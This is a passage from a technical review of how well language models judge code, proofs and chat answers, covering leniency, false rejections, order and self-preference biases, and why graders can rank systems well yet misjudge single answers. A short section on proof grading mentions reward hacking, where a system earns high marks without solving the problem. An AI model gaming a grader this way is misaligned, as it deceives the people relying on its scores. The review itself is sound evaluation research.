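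In Python, the grader rejected 97% of the buggy variants, and the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and buggy code was 61 points, compared with 11 points in the main experiment. Part of the improvement comes from using only functions that the grader had already judged correctly. The rest is probably because small random changes to working code tend to look more out of place than a model's own mistakes, which usually look like sensible solutions.

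### Does a grader favour its own code?

Crupi and colleagues also tested for self-preference. For each grader and each model whose code it graded, they took the share of functions the grader accepted and subtracted the share that passed the tests. A positive result means that the grader overrates that model's code. In Java, GPT-4-turbo's result was 0.41 for its own functions and between 0.19 and 0.35 for other models' functions. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size was negligible. No other grader rated its own code significantly differently from other models' code. For example, GPT-3.5's result was 0.13 for its own functions and 0.14 for CodeLlama 7B's.

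All eight graders overrated model-written code on average and underrated human-written code. GPT-4-turbo's result for human functions was −0.47, meaning that it rejected 47% of the correct ones. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model, but they had kept only tasks whose human solution passed the tests, so no grader could have overrated human code.

That is still well above the 28% that GPT-4-turbo rejected among all correct Java functions. But the human solutions cover every task, while the correct model-written functions cover only tasks that a model solved, so it may have rejected more human code because the tasks were harder.

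### Choosing between a right and a wrong program

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 26 graders the easier task of picking the correct answer from two. The 5,352 pairs of answers are based on competition problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. The answers are programs in 2,103 pairs, repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and test cases in 840. A program or repair counts as correct only if it passes every test. Both answers in a pair usually come from the same strong model, so the mistakes are often subtle. The general-purpose graders first wrote their own solution and then picked a winner, with no ties allowed. Each grader saw every pair in both orders.

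The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the graders. Guessing would score 50.

| Grader | Programs, easy | Programs, medium | Programs, hard | Programs, all | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 90 | 62 | 82 | 82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 99 | 89 | 56 | 79 | 80 |
| QwQ-32B | 99 | 90 | 49 | 77 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94 | 78 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 | 62 | 44 | 58 | 59 |
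| Self-Taught-70B | 72 | 61 | 43 | 57 | 56 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 60 | 52 | 51 | 54 | 53 |

The top four are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Even small reasoning models did much better than the others. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, a model almost nine times its size that Meta had trained for grading. Special training for grading didn't help reasoning models much. RM-R1-32B, which had such training, averaged 63%, behind general-purpose models of the same size.

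Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many of the strongest graders had judged them correctly, and labelled those with the fewest correct judgements "hard". Sorting like this produces low scores even if no pair is harder than any other. If several graders tossed coins and someone collected the pairs with the fewest correct tosses, accuracy on those pairs would be far below 50%. This explains how good graders can do worse than guessing in the "hard" column, and why AceCodeRM-7B, which is close to guessing everywhere, beats QwQ-32B there. The drop from 99% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore doesn't show how much accuracy falls on harder programming problems.

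But the split into easy, medium and hard pairs reflects more than chance. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) reports a new run with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in which accuracy was 94% on easy pairs, 75% on medium ones and 45% on hard ones. If the hard pairs had been hard only by chance, accuracy on them would have returned to the overall average of about 73%. So on many of the hard pairs, the wrong program consistently looks at least as good to these graders as the right one.

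### Order and authorship

Swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second answer in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the correct program came first, but for repairs it was more accurate when the correct one came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed the least. The accuracies reported above are averages over both orders, so grading each pair only once could give a result several points higher or lower.

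Accuracy also depended on which model had written the programs. When Jiang and colleagues gave twelve graders only the code, average accuracy was 79% on pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on Claude's programs but only 73% on its own. Some graders were also unusually accurate on one model's programs compared with the other graders, as QwQ-32B was on Claude's. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that coding style or formatting affects the verdicts.

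Problem difficulty could be another reason. A pair exists only if the same model solved the problem in one attempt and failed in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro is better at programming, so the problems it sometimes fails are likely to be harder than those Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes fails. The benchmark can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of style, because each model's pairs come from a different set of problems.

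The text around the code had a smaller effect. Giving the graders the author's whole reply, with its explanation, raised average accuracy from 70.3% to 71.4%, and removing the comments from the code lowered it to 69.3%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with the whole reply.

### Separate scores and tied scores

Jiang and colleagues also had ten graders score each program separately from 1 to 5, and counted a success when the correct program scored higher. The graders did badly by this count, mostly because about half the pairs tied. Picking at random between two tied programs would be right half the time, so the fifth column below gives half credit for ties, as AUROC does. All figures are percentages.

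| Grader | Correct program higher | Wrong program higher | Tie | Ties split evenly | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5 | 7.6 | 46.9 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 7.3 | 46.6 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 11.4 | 49.2 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1 | 16.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 44.8 | 67.1 |

When ties are excluded, most of the apparent disadvantage of separate scores disappears for Qwen3-14B, which gave the correct program the higher score 86% of the time. Pairwise grading is still more accurate for every model, and by a wide margin for some. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored programs separately, it favoured the wrong one more often than the correct one, but it chose correctly in 67% of direct comparisons. These differences are approximate, because the percentages for separate scores appear to cover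 a subset of 1,011 pairs, while the pairwise figures cover all 2,103.

Ties are more harmful when each program needs its own verdict. If a correct and an incorrect program have the same score, any cut-off accepts or rejects both, so one verdict is wrong. If the incorrect program scores higher, at least one verdict is wrong. These two cases make up 54.5% of the pairs for Qwen3-14B, so no cut-off could give it more than about 73% accuracy on the individual programs.

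The benchmark also has a best-of-N test, which imitates choosing among several attempts. Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and compared each correct one with all the wrong ones. A grader succeeded only if it picked the correct program every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs but in only 42% with its own. The best grader on Gemini's programs, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 44%. The rule is strict, since a grader that is right in 80% of single comparisons would get four independent ones all right only 41% of the time. In practice, a knockout between five programs can still end with a correct one even if the grader makes some mistakes.

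### Rejecting code that works

GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong Java functions in the study by Crupi and colleagues. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports nearly the opposite problem. It covers more than 700 short Python tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program, from HumanEval, MBPP (a set of basic programming tasks) and QuixBugs (classic algorithms with known defects). Five models judged every program under three prompts. The shortest prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, a longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest also asked for a corrected program if the answer was no.

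The table gives false rejection rates in percent.

| Grader | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
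| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |

Even with the shortest prompt, every grader rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. With the longest prompt, false rejections rose for every model on every benchmark. Asking only for an explanation raised false rejections sharply for GPT-4o and Llama but lowered them for Mistral.

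False acceptances were much rarer on HumanEval and MBPP. GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt and none with the longer ones. But with the longer prompts it also rejected more of the correct programs, which make up half of the set, so its overall accuracy fell from about 86% to 63%. On MBPP, the longest prompt removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 false acceptances but added 267 false rejections. A team that cares only about keeping bugs out might still prefer that prompt.

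Some of these differences may be noise. The same paper reports a new baseline for the longest prompt in a later experiment, and there Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval is 46.0% instead of 36.0%. The increases for GPT-4o are far too large for such variation to explain. MBPP's short descriptions probably also cause errors, because a reference solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings, a problem the paper acknowledges for benchmarks in general.

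Both longer prompts seem to push the model towards finding fault by asking it to justify its verdict or repair the code. They ask for the verdict first, so the written explanation can't influence the verdict, and these results don't show that reasoning makes graders worse. The reasoning models in CodeJudgeBench, which worked through the code before they answered, did much better than the other graders.

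In their explanations for 4,190 false rejections, the models said the logic was wrong in 48% of cases, often without giving an example of an input that would fail. They added a requirement that the task didn't contain in 14%, claimed a boundary error, such as `<` in place of `≤`, in 13%, and misread the task in 12%. They rarely complained about style or speed.

A correct rejection could also come with a wrong explanation. When GPT-4o, given the longest prompt, correctly rejected buggy programs, it named the right type of bug in 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. It described the right symptom in at least 95% of cases, but this is easier because the symptom of many bugs is just "incorrect output".

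### Why one study finds leniency and another strictness

The two studies probably differ most in their choice of wrong programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* uses correct solutions with one defect introduced, such as a missing step or a wrong operator, while Crupi and colleagues mostly use failed attempts by models. GPT-4-turbo also handled inserted defects well, accepting at most 12% of the functions into which a tool had inserted a bug, compared with half of the failed Java attempts. A low false acceptance rate on inserted bugs is therefore weak evidence of how well a grader will detect a model's own mistakes.

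The tasks and models also differ. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short, self-contained functions, while CoderEval's tasks come from larger projects. GPT-4-turbo wasn't lenient everywhere, since it rejected 54% of the correct Python functions.

GPT-4o separated correct programs from wrong ones far better than GPT-4-turbo did, though on programs where this was easier. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o accepted 74% of the correct HumanEval programs and 2% of the buggy ones, a gap of 71 points. GPT-4-turbo's gap on Java functions was 22 points. A stricter cut-off can't explain the whole contrast, because a stricter grader with the same ability would accept fewer correct programs as well as fewer wrong ones.

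### Agreement with human scores

Graders look better on some tasks when their scores are compared with human scores instead of test results. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, collected 450 outputs from code models: 150 translations between programming languages, 150 generated functions and 150 code summaries. Two experts scored each output from 1 to 5. For each task, the table shows the Pearson correlation of the best grader and the best text-overlap metric with the experts' average score.

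| Task | Best grader | Best overlap metric | Between the two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Generation | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Summarization | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

For translation, the best grader was GPT-4o with BatchEval, a method that scores ten outputs at a time over several rounds. It agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other. A single plain request to GPT-4o did nearly as well, at 0.79.

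For generated functions, the graders' lead over text-overlap metrics is small and depends on which correlation coefficient is used. On Spearman's ρ, the overlap metric METEOR scores 0.67 and the best grader 0.66. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o's Pearson correlation was only 0.57. Wang and colleagues point out that these tasks mostly require calling the right project functions with the right arguments, which a metric can detect by comparing the code with the reference solution, whereas the graders had no reference solution.

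The graders failed at judging summaries, giving high marks to long, step-by-step accounts of the code where the experts wanted a short statement of its purpose. GPT-4o gave one such summary 5 out of 5, while the experts gave it 2.75.

A correlation of 0.81 with experts is much higher than anything in the comparisons with tests, but it measures agreement with the experts' judgement, since Wang and colleagues ran no tests. The experts scored readability as well as faithfulness to the task before giving an overall mark. Like the usefulness ratings on CoNaLa, such marks can be high for a program that fails.

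Wang and colleagues also tried pairwise grading with ties allowed, and concluded that it was inaccurate and inconsistent. On translations, G-Eval with GPT-4o was right in 64.7% of comparisons but supposedly gave the same judgement in only 17.3% of cases after the two outputs had swapped places. These figures can't both be right. If the judgement changes with the order, at most one of the two answers is correct, so accuracy could be at most

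$$0.173+\frac{1-0.173}{2}\approx0.587.$$

A likely explanation is that the calculation compared the labels "first" and "second" without allowing for the swap. A grader that picks the same output both times has to change its label, so it would look inconsistent. This would also explain why Llama 2, whose accuracy was close to guessing, had the highest reported consistency. The accuracy figures are unaffected, but the paper's case against pairwise grading is weaker than it looks.

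Stronger models still often disagree with developers about which output is better. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the output developers preferred 53% to 68% of the time, depending on the type of coding task. Developers may prefer one working program to another for many reasons, so these figures don't measure how well the models recognise correct code.

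### Results from 2026

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tested Claude models on 200 changes to real codebases, half of them correct. The prompt included a known correct change, and the model had to decide whether the new one was equivalent. In a single call without tools, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 80%. When the prompt also contained the full text of the changed files, they reached 87.5% and 82%. Even a simple measure of text similarity to the known correct change, with the best possible cut-off, was right 73% of the time.

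Results are lower without a reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) collected 517 attempts at 13 new contest problems by people working with AI tools. Neither the programs nor their verdicts are public, so the graders can't have seen them in training. Four models estimated the probability that each attempt would pass. Claude's AUROC was 0.70 and Gemini's was 0.77, a difference too small to be reliable with this much data.

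The two models differed more clearly on a second test, in which Amin and colleagues inserted single defects into accepted programs and compared their scores with those of programs given harmless edits. Claude was ahead, 0.84 to 0.75. As with GPT-4-turbo, being good at spotting inserted bugs did not mean being good at judging real attempts. The graders' performance also depended heavily on the task description. An earlier prompt gave them only an identifier for each problem, and adding the full problem statement raised AUROC by 0.13 to 0.30.

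*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest accuracies for unaided reading. Its benchmark, USACO-Judge, has 900 C++ programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. Five models and five human competitors wrote the programs. One third of the programs are correct, so a grader that rejects every program scores 67%. The table gives accuracy in percent for models that answered in one go and could not run code.

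| Grader | Easier divisions | Harder divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.1 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.7 | 82.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 66.9 |
| Reject everything | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The best result on the harder problems was 90.8%, but two models did no better than a grader that rejects every program. A second benchmark in the same study doesn't show this weakness because it contains only faulty programs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected about 87% of them, more than Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected 85% of the programs with obvious faults and 76% of those whose faults the original tests had missed.

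Deng and colleagues don't list false rejection rates for these models, but their other figures set limits on them. With each rejection, a grader normally also had to supply a small program that generates an input on which the candidate fails. Claude Opus 4.8 found a valid failing input for 87.6% of the wrong programs in the harder divisions, so it must have rejected at least that many. Let r be the share of wrong programs it rejected and a the share of correct programs it accepted. There are twice as many wrong programs as correct ones, so

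$$0.824=\tfrac23\,r+\tfrac13\,a.$$

Claude Opus 4.8 rejected at least 87.6% of the wrong programs in the harder divisions (r), which means it accepted at most 72% of the correct ones (a) and wrongly rejected at least 28%. Its kappa was between 0.54 and 0.60, far above GPT-4-turbo's 0.21 on Java functions. In the easier divisions, the same calculation gives a false rejection rate between about 5% and 16%.

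## Why can a grader rank systems well and still misjudge single answers?

In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones, so a single verdict is weak evidence of whether a program is correct. Over enough problems, its verdicts can still rank two code models correctly, as long as it makes the same kinds of mistakes about both.

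### Apparent accuracy

Suppose a system solves a share p of the problems, and the grader accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The grader then accepts sp correct answers and f(1 − p) wrong ones, so the system appears to have an accuracy of

$$q=sp+f(1-p)=f+(s-f)\,p.$$

This is a straight line with slope s − f. If the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, the slope is positive and a better system gets a higher score.

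If a grader accepts 72% of correct answers (s = 0.72) and 50% of wrong ones (f = 0.50), a system with a true accuracy of 40% appears to have 58.8%, and one with 60% appears to have 63.2%. The grader still ranks the two correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 4.4, or 22% of its true size. It also overstates the accuracy of every system below about 64% and understates it for every system above that.

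A smaller gap takes more problems to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, with a separate random set of problems for each system, each system has to answer about

$$n\approx7.85\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)+q_2(1-q_2)}{(q_1-q_2)^2}$$

problems. That is 94 problems if tests decide which answers are correct and about 1,900 if the grader does, or roughly 20 times as many. Most of the increase comes from the square of the shrinkage, since 1/0.22² is 20.7. HumanEval has 164 problems.

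A grader can therefore agree poorly with the tests on single answers and still rank systems perfectly. For a system that solves half the problems, Cohen's kappa between grader and tests is s − f, which is 0.22 here. But if the grader's error rates are the same for every system and the number of problems is unlimited, the correlation between true and apparent accuracy across systems is exactly 1.

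*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that a grader can rank systems correctly while misjudging single answers. When answers are either right or wrong, one grader recovers the true order if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every system, even if those rates are unknown. If the grader treats its own answers differently from other systems' answers, two graders and four systems are enough to recover the order.

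The guarantee fails when the true quality has three or more levels. Suppose answers are wrong (0 points), partly right (1) or right (2), and a grader that overlooks small flaws gives them average scores of 0.2, 1.8 and 1.9. One system is right half the time and wrong half the time, so its true average is 1.0 and the grader gives it 1.05. Another is partly right 90% of the time and otherwise wrong, so its true average is 0.9, but the grader gives it 1.64. The grader ranks the worse system higher even though it scores answers of the same quality the same way for both systems.

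A five-point scale such as ICE-Score's doesn't cause this problem by itself if the ground truth is pass or fail. The average score is still linear in p, as long as every system's failing programs get the same average score. That condition is hard to meet in practice, because one model's failures may be near misses that earn a 3, while another's are unfinished functions that earn a 0.

### How the order breaks

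Suppose the grader is a little more lenient towards the weaker system and accepts 60% of its wrong answers instead of 50%.

| System | True accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 40% + 20 points = 60% | 72% | 50% | 63.2% |
| Weaker, same error rates | 40% | 72% | 50% | 58.8% |
| Weaker, graded more leniently | 40% | 72% | 60% | 64.8% |

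The weaker system now ranks ahead. Any false acceptance rate above 57.3% for the weaker system is enough to cause this, so seven or eight points of extra leniency cancel a 20-point difference in accuracy. Testing on more problems would only make the wrong order look more certain.

Differences of that size are plausible. In CodeJudgeBench, average accuracy differed by 17 points depending on which model wrote the programs, although problem difficulty may explain part of that.

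By the same formula, a grader can overrate one system more than another even when it treats both the same way. Crupi and colleagues measured self-preference by subtracting pass rates from acceptance rates. If s = 0.72 and f = 0.50 for every system, that difference is 18.8 percentage points for a system with 40% accuracy and 3.2 for one with 60%. Comparing s and f between systems would be a cleaner test of favouritism.

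### Recognising hard problems instead of wrong answers

Agreement on single answers can also look much better than it is. The grader in the earlier example gives every program for an easy task a 4 and every program for a hard task a 1. If only a 4 counts as accepted, it accepts 90% of the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones. The formula predicts an excellent ranking from those rates. But any system that answers as many easy problems as hard ones will appear to be 50% accurate, however good it is. The error rates are pooled over one mixture of programs and don't apply to each system separately.

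For correlations, the effect of difficulty can be separated out. Let $B_x$ be the share of the variance in the grader's scores that lies between problems, and $B_y$ the same share for the true quality. If every problem has the same number of answers, the pooled correlation is

$$r=\sqrt{B_xB_y}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-B_x)(1-B_y)}\;r_{\text{within}},$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ correlates the problem averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ correlates what remains after subtracting them.

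GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg (2026) compared the scores with stored quality labels in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the grader's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the formula, the within-prompt part contributes about 0.06 of the 0.47, so a grader that could not tell the four answers apart would still have reached a pooled correlation of 0.41.

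Always choosing the best answer would have improved on choosing at random. Choosing the highest-scored answer achieved only 21% of that improvement. GPT-5 picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time.

Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt often tied. Landesberg had GPT-5 directly compare the answers in 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the labels differed, and it chose the better answer 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that did not show up when it scored answers separately. These labels measure the quality of chat answers, not whether code passes tests, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

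A grader's general harshness on hard problems does less harm when comparing systems than when judging single answers. It lowers the scores of all the systems, so it tends to cancel out in the comparison, but only if they all answer the same problems.

### Rankings by graders and by people

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence on how often error rates stay similar enough for the order of systems to hold. The study tested 48 graders on the answers of 63 systems to 500 instructions. Forty graders came from pairing each of ten language models with four ways of asking for a judgement. The other eight were reward models, which are trained to output a score directly. The researchers turned the scores into rankings of the systems and compared them with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

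The best grader, Qwen2.5-72B using five verbal labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, which means the two agreed on the order of about 92% of pairs of systems. Several reward models with only 8 billion parameters performed similarly to much larger language models.

Graders that did better on RewardBench, a test of single choices between two answers, were not always better at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues note that differences in prompts and reward models overfitted to RewardBench may play a part. But the theory predicts some mismatch, since a benchmark of single choices counts a grader's errors regardless of which systems they affect.

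Most graders shared some of these errors. They were too generous to a model called Athene-70B, often ranking it first, and too harsh on GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the graders. Averaging the verdicts of several graders wouldn't remove these shared errors. Graders whose bias varied more between systems also tended to rank the systems less accurately (r = −0.56).

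Under the simple formula, constant error rates should shrink the gaps between systems, but many graders widened them. Where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B usually did so more than 90% of the time. Human votes may be noisy, which would make the human gaps too small, or the graders may recognise strong systems by their style and reward it. Gera and colleagues can't settle which explanation is right. If it is style, a grader could rank systems well while hardly checking their answers, and it would be of little use for judging a single answer.

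The most recent evidence is less favourable. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five graders judge 4,000 pairs of chat answers from nine systems, with one human vote per pair. They preregistered a prediction that the median tau with the human ranking would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

| Grader | Kappa, single pairs | Tau, nine systems | Pairs of systems in the wrong order (of 36) |
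|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly reproduced the human ranking of systems, even though its kappa on single pairs was only 0.30. Still, the graders with higher kappas also ranked systems better here, so weak agreement on single pairs isn't harmless. Two of the three cheap models, Flash-Lite and Haiku, beat the larger ones, while the third, GPT-6 Luna, came last. But the comparison only measures how well graders match the preferences of Chatbot Arena's users, so it doesn't show which grader is better at recognising correct answers.

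More verdicts did not make the weaker graders reliable. Han and Kim drew samples of up to 100 verdicts on 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably match that preference on 16 pairs, and Opus 5.5 did not on eight. On those pairs, the win rate from the grader's verdicts was on the wrong side of 50% or very close to it. Han and Kim connect this to work by Dorner and colleagues, who showed that bias can distort a ranking even when a grader's accuracy is high.

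### Does a second grader confirm a ranking?

Without human labels, the obvious check is to repeat the comparison with another grader. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) did this with German law exams in *BenGER*. Twelve systems each wrote solutions to 15 cases, and six graders marked the same solutions out of 100, using a reference solution and a detailed marking scheme. The pass mark was 50.

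| Grader | Average pass rate | Rank correlation with GPT-5.4-mini's order | System ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | – | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 0.97 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 0.95 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59% | 0.94 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 0.92 | GPT-5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88% | 0.92 | GPT-5.4 |

Pass rates for the same solutions ranged from 58% to 88% across graders, but the order of the systems hardly changed. All six graders ranked the same five systems at the top, the same four in the middle and the same three at the bottom. The order varied only within those groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, came second under GPT-5.4-mini, fifth under Qwen3.5-397B and fourth when it graded itself.

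Pass rates from different graders are therefore not comparable, but a large difference between two systems will probably appear under both graders. Swapping graders can't show that the order is right, and there is no human ranking of the twelve systems to check it against, because people marked only 15 of the solutions written by language models. On those 15, GPT-5.4-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the average human mark, and the kappa for pass or fail was 0.40. The people also disagreed with each other, with an average gap of 24 points between the highest and lowest mark for a solution.

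*BenGER* also shows that a metric unsuited to marking law exams can still closely reproduce a grader's ranking of systems. Nagl and colleagues calculated BERTScore, the general-text forerunner of CodeBERTScore, for answers to 581 published exam cases. BERTScore only measures how similar an answer is to the reference solution. Its correlation with the grader's score was just 0.37 for single answers, but the rank correlation was 0.97 for the averages of the twelve systems.

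*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) found the same contrast between graders. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. On average, the graders' rankings of the models correlated with each other at 0.99, but their scores for single outputs correlated at only 0.72.

They also give an example of graders agreeing on a mistake. A model had written a pitch for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China, and the graders gave it more than 9 out of 10, praising its formatting and confident projections. None pointed out that China had banned that kind of business in 2021. Han and Kim found a smaller case of this. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite, which come from different companies, agreed on all 23 clear pairs of systems and were wrong about the same one.

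### Mathematical proofs, by model and one at a time

Proofs are closer to code than chat answers are, because experts can decide whether a proof is correct. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMO-Bench, a set of benchmarks built around problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the benchmarks has 60 problems that require a full proof, and experts mark each proof from 0 to 7. The automatic grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines.

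Across 14 public models, the grader's average marks correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems that Google tested while developing its gold-medal model, the correlation was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

Models were less reliable at judging single proofs. In a separate benchmark, they sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the automatic grader, was right 44% of the time.

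Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors in single marks, and the models in the second benchmark had neither a reference solution nor guidelines. Both reasons are sensible, but the two conditions changed at once, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. Even with the reference solution, the automatic grader sometimes missed major logical errors or was too harsh on correct proofs that used an unusual approach. Luong and colleagues recommend human verification wherever the mark on an individual proof matters.

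Grading errors caused by unusual routes may affect some systems more than others, since some will take such routes more often. Systems built to score well with a grader are another risk. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which reports results on these proof problems, notes that the automatic grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. It treats a gap between the grader's marks and the experts' as a possible sign of reward hacking, where a system finds ways to earn high marks without solving the problem. In the formula, reward hacking raises f for that system alone.

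### Few systems, far apart

With 14 models, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.93 runs from about 0.79 to 0.98. That range is optimistic because it assumes a regular spread of scores. On the advanced proof problems, experts gave twelve of the 14 models less than 25% of the points, one 37.6%, and Google's gold-medal model 65.7%. That model accounts for about 60% of the variance in the experts' scores, so a grader that recognised how good it was would get much of the way to a high correlation, however it scored the other 13.

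Han and Kim's study covered only nine systems, too few for tau alone to distinguish a biased grader from a merely noisy one. For every grader, they simulated a version whose disagreements with the human votes were random instead of favouring particular systems. The observed tau was always within the simulated range.

A wide range of ability raises the correlation too. If the true accuracies of the systems have a standard deviation of σ and each system answers n problems, then with constant error rates and independent verdicts the correlation between true and apparent accuracy is about

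$$r\approx\frac{(s-f)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{(s-f)^2\sigma^2+q(1-q)/n}}.$$

Here are the values for s = 0.72 and f = 0.50, with the systems spread evenly over each range.

| True accuracies | 164 problems | 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 45% to 55% | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The grader is equally good in every cell. Someone could validate it on 1,000 problems with a mix of weak and strong models, report a correlation of 0.93, and then use it to compare versions of one model that differ by a few points, where its rankings are much less reliable.

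In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in widely used automatic benchmarks. They first compared each benchmark's ranking of all systems with Chatbot Arena's, as is usual. Then they kept only the pairs of systems with close benchmark scores, defining "close" by the size of improvement that recent papers typically reported.

| Benchmark | Tau, all systems | "Close" means less than | Tau, close pairs only |
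|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 2 points | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 2 points | 0.21 |
| MT-bench | 0.79 | 0.5 points | 0.35 |

For AlpacaEval, a tau of 0.87 means that about 93% of pairs of systems are in the same order as in the human ranking. A tau of 0.20 means that 60% are, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because the human ranking is also uncertain when two systems are nearly equal. But the improvement from a new training method is usually about as small as the difference between such systems, and the correlation over all systems gives little reason to trust a grader's measurement of it.

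The base models in Song and colleagues' pool have a similar effect. These models have not been trained to follow instructions, and their outputs are sometimes incoherent. Average scores ranged from 1.2 for the worst base model to 7.8 for DeepSeek-R1, so a correlation of 0.99 between graders mostly reflects obvious differences. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes the same problem in research on search engines, where a high correlation between rankings can hide disagreement about individual documents, and recommends also measuring agreement on individual labels.

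## How are the steps of a reasoning chain graded?

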